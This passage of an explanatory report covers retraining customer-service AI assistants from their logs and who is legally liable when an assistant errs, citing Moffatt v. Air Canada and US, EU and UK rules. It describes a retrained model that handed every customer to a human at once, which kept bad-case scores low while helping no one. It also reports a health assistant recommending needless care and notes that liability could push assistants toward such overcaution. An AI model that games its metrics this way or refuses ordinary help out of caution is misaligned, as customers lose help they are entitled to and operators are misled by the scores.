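| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 1.7 higher |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

Bad cases fell by more than two thirds, to less than half the rate of the model that CARE replaced, while simulation accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Both columns come from the same simulated conversations, graded in two ways, so the drop in bad cases is not a live result. Most of the improvement was in how the assistant handled a conversation, which simulation accuracy mostly doesn't measure because it is based on required steps and final records. An operator with only the accuracy figure would have seen about six more passes in 559 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and might have abandoned the project.

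Selecting by pass rate would also have picked the wrong version in the last round, when accuracy fell by 1.1 points while bad cases halved. Whether that change was an improvement depends on which cases failed. The combined score counts every failure equally, so a version that was slightly more polite but sometimes refunded the wrong order could pass the gate. An airline would do better to set a separate limit on wrong payments and reject any version that exceeds it, whatever its other gains.

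Round 1 improved on both simulated measures, but in the first live result its satisfaction fell further behind GPT-5.4's. The early periods had few ratings, so this may be noise. The later rounds look better, but the differences from GPT-5.4 in rounds 4 and 5 are not statistically significant either. The two models could be equally good, or either could be somewhat better.

#### Variants that collapsed

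The researchers repeated the last round with other training methods, using the same corrections. Supervised fine-tuning made the model emit tool calls without stopping, and they abandoned it after a trial with a single case. With direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, the model learned to hand the customer to a human in its first turn. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, but its bad-case rate was only 1.88%, lower than that of the version Meituan released, because ending the conversation at once left few decisions to get wrong. An operator that tracked only bad cases would have chosen this model, even though it was useless to most customers.

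Jiang and colleagues attribute both collapses to training on only a few hundred fixed texts. The same kind of supervised training had worked at the start with about 50 times as many. The result is therefore a reason for caution with small sets of corrections, not evidence that fine-tuning fails in general.

Meituan also tried four versions of the self-distillation loss. Bad-case rates ranged from 1.79% to 2.87%, and accuracy from 90.9% to 94.1%. The version with the lowest bad-case rate also had the lowest accuracy. Meituan released the version with the best combined score on the 559 cases. Its 1.97% bad-case rate comes from that same test, so it probably slightly understates the true rate. But all four versions had far fewer bad cases than round 4, so the choice among them accounts for little of the improvement.

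#### Who judged the results

A Meituan team ran the study with academic collaborators, and the company saves money if the new model is good enough to replace GPT-5.4. Fully replacing it cut the cost per order handled by 70.5%. An external language model did the judging, and the researchers have not yet reported how well its verdicts agree with those of human reviewers in the languages involved, or how often attribution was right.

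The comparison with GPT-5.4 has another weakness. The new model was trained on corrections to failures that the inspection procedure had found in live traffic, and the same procedure graded the test. The test cases were kept separate from the training cases, so the model could not have memorised them, but it could still have learned the procedure's standards, which GPT-5.4 was not trained on. The difference between 11 bad cases and about 26 is unlikely to be chance, but human reviewers who had no part in the training might find a smaller one.

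### Labels from support staff

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collects labels from its human support staff, the "agents" of the title. An assistant drafts two replies to a customer's message, and the employee decides what to send. While handling the case, the employee records which draft is better, whether they used it and why, whether the documents it drew on were relevant, and what information was missing. In a pilot, 40 employees labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, without falling behind colleagues who labelled none.

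Updating the models took weeks instead of three months. The share of replies that were correct and within policy rose from 85.1% with the original system to 88.2%. Training on labels collected afterwards in spreadsheets had reached 86.8%, so the labels from live work added a modest amount. Nearly 12% of drafts were still incorrect or outside policy, so it remains important for an employee to read them before the customer does.

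Even trained staff can prefer the wrong reply. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the drafts that employees clearly preferred, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the match between the model's cited sources and the staff's fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that employees had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the match rose to 0.137. Employees have more reason to check a reply when they are sending it to a real customer than when they are only choosing the better-looking of two.

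Staff can recognise missing information that an automated inspector may not know exists, such as an unwritten exception. Their labels for missing knowledge passed review 76.5% of the time when they made them during the case and 63.9% when they made them later. The delay made little difference to their other labels. CARE is better suited to an assistant that talks to customers on its own, because no employee is there to label the conversation. One way to combine the two methods is to have staff review a sample of the external model's diagnoses.

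### Indiscriminate retraining and forgetting

Logs contain wrong labels and failures that training can't fix, so training on all of them can make a model worse. Atreja, White and colleagues at Fastino Labs tested this in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), using small models and synthetic logs with gradually increasing noise. Naive retraining lowered performance by up to 43 points. Their own system, in which a language model diagnoses the failures and chooses the training data, improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios. The 43-point drop was the worst case on the company's own benchmark, so a typical operator should expect a smaller one.

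Pioneer Agent's remedy is still useful. Corrected examples make up 40% to 60% of its training data, and another 25% to 35% are hard negatives, which look similar but need a different answer. If the airline adds an example of a passenger who gets a refund because the airline cancelled her flight, it should also add one of a passenger who cancelled herself and gets nothing. Otherwise the model may learn to grant every refund.

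The remaining 10% to 20% come from the earlier training data and help prevent forgetting, where a model loses one ability while learning another. Zhao and colleagues found that training on a mix of old and new labels worked better than training on new labels alone, for both recent and old cases. Pioneer Agent also rejects a new model if it fails more than two of the test cases that the old model passed. This limit is strict, but it can only catch losses that the test cases cover.

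### When the rules change

A correction can become outdated within a month. Suppose the airline gave passengers seven days to claim a refund and now gives them 14. An old example in which the assistant refuses a claim on day ten contradicts the new policy. CARE keeps such examples, but only together with the rules that applied at the time, because without those rules in the input the example would teach the model the wrong answer. With them, the model may learn to read the deadline in its input instead of memorising "seven days".

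Jiang and colleagues simulated only the latest procedures, so their results can't show whether a model would follow an older or future version. An airline could easily test this by running the same refund case with deadlines of 7, 14 and 30 days and checking that the answer changes each time. Until the model passes, it is safer to have code enforce the deadline.

### Permission to train on conversations

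A customer who asks for help with a refund hasn't obviously agreed to have her conversation used for training. Reviewing the conversation to correct her booking helps her directly, whereas training on it helps later customers and the company. Jiang and colleagues say that collecting conversations requires explicit authorisation, but they don't say whether customers or managers must give it.

Withdrawing permission is also harder after training. Deleting a transcript doesn't remove its influence on the model's weights. CARE links each correction to the conversation it came from, which would let an operator leave that conversation out of the next round of training. Removing the conversation's influence completely would mean going back to a version of the model from before it was used and repeating every later round without it. An operator should ask for permission to train separately from permission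 to provide the service, and tell users before they agree that deletion may not undo earlier training.

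## Who is responsible when the advice or action is wrong

Retraining an assistant may stop it from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't repay a user who has already lost money. The company that caused the mistake may not be the one that has to compensate her or the one that could have prevented it.

Suppose the passenger with the cancelled flight accepts the 6:10 seat, but a fault in the model supplier's servers makes the assistant tell her the flight leaves in the evening. She misses it and the wedding. Although the supplier caused the error, the airline will probably have to compensate her, because her contract is with the airline, not the supplier. The airline could also have prevented the loss cheaply by having the app show the departure time from the booking system. It may be able to recover the money from the supplier, though supplier contracts often cap the amount.

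Even if an engineer traces a fault to the supplier, the airline may still be liable. When lawmakers choose a rule for who pays, the most important consideration is who could have prevented the error, because making anyone else pay won't make the next error less likely.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers who had already flown could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied six days after the death, but the airline would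 not reduce the fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, and said that its contract terms protected it. The airline never explained the first argument, which the tribunal paraphrased as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is just part of the company's website.

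The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The tribunal found all of them:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt, so it had to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate.
2. **A false or misleading statement.** The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot, and an employee had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words".
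3. **Carelessness.** Air Canada didn't explain why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no way to know which part of the site was right.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The contract defence failed because Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms. The airline also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure of about $380 each way that the airline had given Moffatt by phone. The tribunal awarded $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The decision's figures give damages of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

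The third step is the weakest. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal inferred carelessness from an unexplained wrong answer. An operator that could produce its tests and monitoring records would have a better chance of contesting this step. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and other courts don't have to follow it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and it makes other courts likely to reach the same result, since the main idea is only that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers.

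The case doesn't settle who is responsible when the assistant belongs to neither the buyer nor the seller. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT, Air Canada would have said nothing false. OpenAI doesn't sell bereavement fares, and a claimant would have to show that the company owed a duty of care when describing another company's rules. The case also doesn't cover assistants that act for the buyer, because Air Canada's chatbot only gave information and Moffatt bought the tickets.

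### A purchase the user did not want

Suppose the man who needs a washing machine no more than 60 cm deep gives an independent shopping assistant his payment details and tells it to buy one. It buys the $380 machine, which is 64 cm deep. The shop's page listed the correct depth, but the model missed it. The operator could have prevented the error with a few lines of code that compare the listed depth with the 60 cm limit.

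It is much less clear who has to compensate him. The shop delivered exactly what his assistant ordered. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract for its user even if he never looked at the terms. He may be able to return the machine under the shop's policy. If he can't, he will probably ask his bank to reverse the payment, and the bank will ask whether he authorised it.

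In the United States, responsibility depends on how the consumer paid. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and bank transfers. *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* summarises their definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else started without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. But the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a consumer hands over credentials so that an agent can pay, the law presumes the transfer is authorised, even if the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. The official commentary on Regulation E applies the same rule to a family member or co-worker who overspends with a borrowed card. The consumer bears the whole loss unless he had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

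The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z govern credit cards and treat a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions. The consumer can still dispute a purchase that he did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

| What went wrong | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
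|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen login or card details | Unauthorised, so the user's loss is limited if he reports it promptly | Unauthorised, so the user loses at most $50 |
| The assistant bought the wrong machine | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, but he may be able to refuse the delivery and dispute the charge |
| The shop sent a different machine | Regulation E gives no general right to dispute the goods | He can dispute the charge |

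Debit card networks have their own dispute rules, which may help him where the law doesn't.

Some attacks on assistants fall between the first two rows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal made it with credentials from a data breach or obtained by fraud. That should cover a thief who uses a fake shop to get card details from an assistant and then uses them himself. The position is less clear if planted text causes the assistant to send the money, because software the user authorised made the payment.

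Lawyers disagree about how well these rules fit AI. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. One difficulty is that the exception for borrowed cards applies when the consumer gave access to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. A language model is neither, so a consumer could argue that the exception doesn't apply. But an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person other than the consumer, so a bank could reply that the software was only the consumer's tool. A court could avoid this problem by treating the company that runs the assistant as the person who had access. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US lobby group, has published a white paper on such gaps, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers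 expect litigation.

### What banks and card networks did in 2026

Several large banks responded by changing their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November 2026, the bank may treat requests from a customer's third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the full terms, under which such transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Customers must monitor their agents and, if they withdraw an agent's permission, keep evidence that they did.

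These terms apply only "subject to applicable law or regulation", which is a large exception for consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives them, so a bank can't use a contract to treat a thief's transfer as authorised. The terms matter more in the washing machine case, where the law already tends to favour the bank. They matter most for business accounts, which Regulation E's limits don't protect. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair.

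Other banks kept outside agents away from customers' money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain services read-only access. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and says its restrictions will last until it has worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises.

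Card networks have concentrated on identifying agents. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International plan to share a way of identifying each agent, certify agents against security and behavioural requirements, and monitor them continuously. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that this work covers payments in Singapore, and that each company already has its own protocol, such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, is also developing standards for agents. These projects don't include rules for who pays when an agent buys the wrong product, but they could provide evidence for deciding that.

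### What a record of the instruction can prove

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank can see what an assistant spent but not what the shopper authorised. A tamper-proof record of the instruction would fill this gap. If the recorded instruction is "washing machine, at most 60 cm deep" and the assistant orders a 64 cm machine, it clearly exceeded its instructions, and nobody needs to examine the AI model to establish that. But if the record also shows that the shopper approved that machine on a confirmation screen that gave its depth, he will find it hard to argue that he never authorised it.

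The record can't prove that the buyer's instruction included everything that mattered to him, such as a machine quiet enough for a sleeping baby. A vague request, such as "a good washing machine", leaves almost nothing to compare with the order. The record also doesn't show whether the shop's measurements were accurate.

Even with perfect proof that the assistant went too far, a consumer may not get the money back from the bank. Under Regulation E's commentary, consumers bear the loss when someone they trusted with a card exceeds their permission. Such proof is more useful against the assistant's operator. PYMNTS reports that an enforcement attorney from New York told a conference panel that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, though this was the attorney's opinion and not a rule.

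The user also needs a copy of the record. Moffatt's most important evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. If only the operator keeps a record, it can check a complaint against that record, but a customer who took no screenshot has to rely on memory.

### The law in December 2026

#### European Union

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so they must pay for the harm even if they were not careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and a company that sells another firm's product under its own name can count as the manufacturer. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by later updates under their control, so a bad round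 of retraining could make them liable.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A patient who suffers lasting harm because a health assistant told her to stay at home might have a claim, but a passenger who loses a $420 refund would not, nor would the man with the wrong washing machine.

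Even the patient faces uncertainty, because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone, whose newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. An assistant's manufacturer could argue that the assistant's advice is also information. The patient could reply that the software itself malfunctioned when it failed to recognise an emergency. Her argument seems stronger, since the assistant produces advice for her particular symptoms, but no court has settled the point.

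The EU AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies and gives users no general right to compensation. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or is used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Travel insurance is not covered, and explaining loan offers does not by itself make an assistant high-risk. The high-risk duties were also due to apply in August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

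In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped people prove negligence claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims for lost money still depend mostly on national contract and negligence law.

#### United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has given the clearest official statement about AI agents. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. An airline, for example, can't defend itself against the regulator by blaming its model supplier. The guidance advises businesses to test agents before release, have people check the agents' work regularly and correct problems quickly.

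The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law it explains is. So a company doesn't break the law by skipping a recommended check, but it does if its assistant then misleads customers about their right to a refund. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can itself fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it may be able to make the business compensate consumers.

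One of the guidance's examples is closer to the independent assistant than *Moffatt* is. It describes a service whose agent asks for a customer's preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business must make the results accurate and disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks offers and any links with suppliers. A separate CMA paper considers an agent that switches providers and buys things for its user. According to the law firm Ashurst, the paper's safeguards include accepting liability for the agent's actions and obtaining mandatory confirmation. This suggests the operator should pay for the washing machine, but it is only a recommendation. A British buyer may not need the operator to pay, because existing rules generally let consumers cancel an online purchase of goods for any reason within 14 days of delivery, though this right doesn't cover flights.

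#### United States

The United States has no comparable federal statute for AI agents. The binding rules are the payment laws, state law on contracts and negligence, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, reports that in September 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson signalled that existing law applies to AI agents, and Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller named liability as an open problem. These statements are compatible because the FTC can act against a company that lies about what its assistant does, but that doesn't decide whether a shopper, a bank or an operator pays for an honest mistake.

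### Whether operators should always pay

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for every loss that its assistant's mistakes cause, and the user wouldn't have to prove carelessness. That is hard for users to prove because they can't inspect the model, the system prompt or the test results. Moffatt proved carelessness largely because Air Canada submitted so little evidence. Strict liability would also spread the cost of a mistake over all of the operator's customers instead of leaving it with the one who was harmed.

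Liability would also give the operator a reason to prevent mistakes that users can't detect. The best evidence for this comes from banking. Zeltser describes four times when liability pushed banks to secure customers' devices, which the banks didn't own. Banks now recognise customers' browsers, protect their mobile apps, analyse their typing rhythm and tie credentials to a particular device, and each measure followed a specific threat, loss or legal action. We can't tell from this history how much liability contributed compared with the banks' own fraud losses. But it shows that companies can make customers safer in places the companies don't control, and that the banks kept offering online banking.

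Opponents argue that operators would withdraw useful help, and American banks' restrictions in 2026 seem to support them. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks now turn away customers' agents. However, Albu reports that the banks have another motive, since agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Bank of America also says it is waiting for liability to be settled, so its restriction is evidence that unclear liability discourages help. A clear rule, even a strict one, might bring some of that help back.

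Strict liability could close a useful service. Suppose an assistant is worth $3 per conversation to its users, but 2% of conversations go wrong and cost the user $50, an average loss of $1 per conversation. The operator earns 60 cents per conversation. If it has to cover every loss, it loses 40 cents per conversation and may shut down, although its users were $2 ahead on average. If it can charge users an extra $1 per conversation, it earns as much as before, and users are still $2 ahead with no risk of a $50 loss. The risk of closure is greatest for free services and for small operators that can't insure against rare but enormous losses, such as a death after bad health advice.

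Guaranteed compensation for an assistant's mistakes could increase use. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments. Fear of paying for the AI's mistakes is a plausible reason for this distrust, though the survey doesn't show that compensation would reduce it.

Operators may also keep an assistant but make it too cautious. If the operator of a health assistant pays for every missed emergency but not for needless hospital visits, the operator's cheapest policy is to have the assistant send almost everyone to hospital. ChatGPT Health already recommended too much care in most of the mild cases in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test. A court could also make the operator pay for needless visits, but few patients would sue over losing an afternoon.

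Strict liability also requires agreement on what counts as a mistake. A mistake is easy to identify when an assistant misstates its operator's own refund rules or buys a machine deeper than the recorded limit. In both cases the operator is also best placed to prevent the error, and there is a strong case for making it pay without proof of carelessness. It is harder to say when advice is mistaken. If the assistant recommends the $450 machine that fits and the buyer later finds it too loud, a court would have to decide whether a careful adviser would have asked where he planned to put it. That is a question about reasonable care, and the operator's answer would depend on what its assistant usually asks and how the operator tested those questions.
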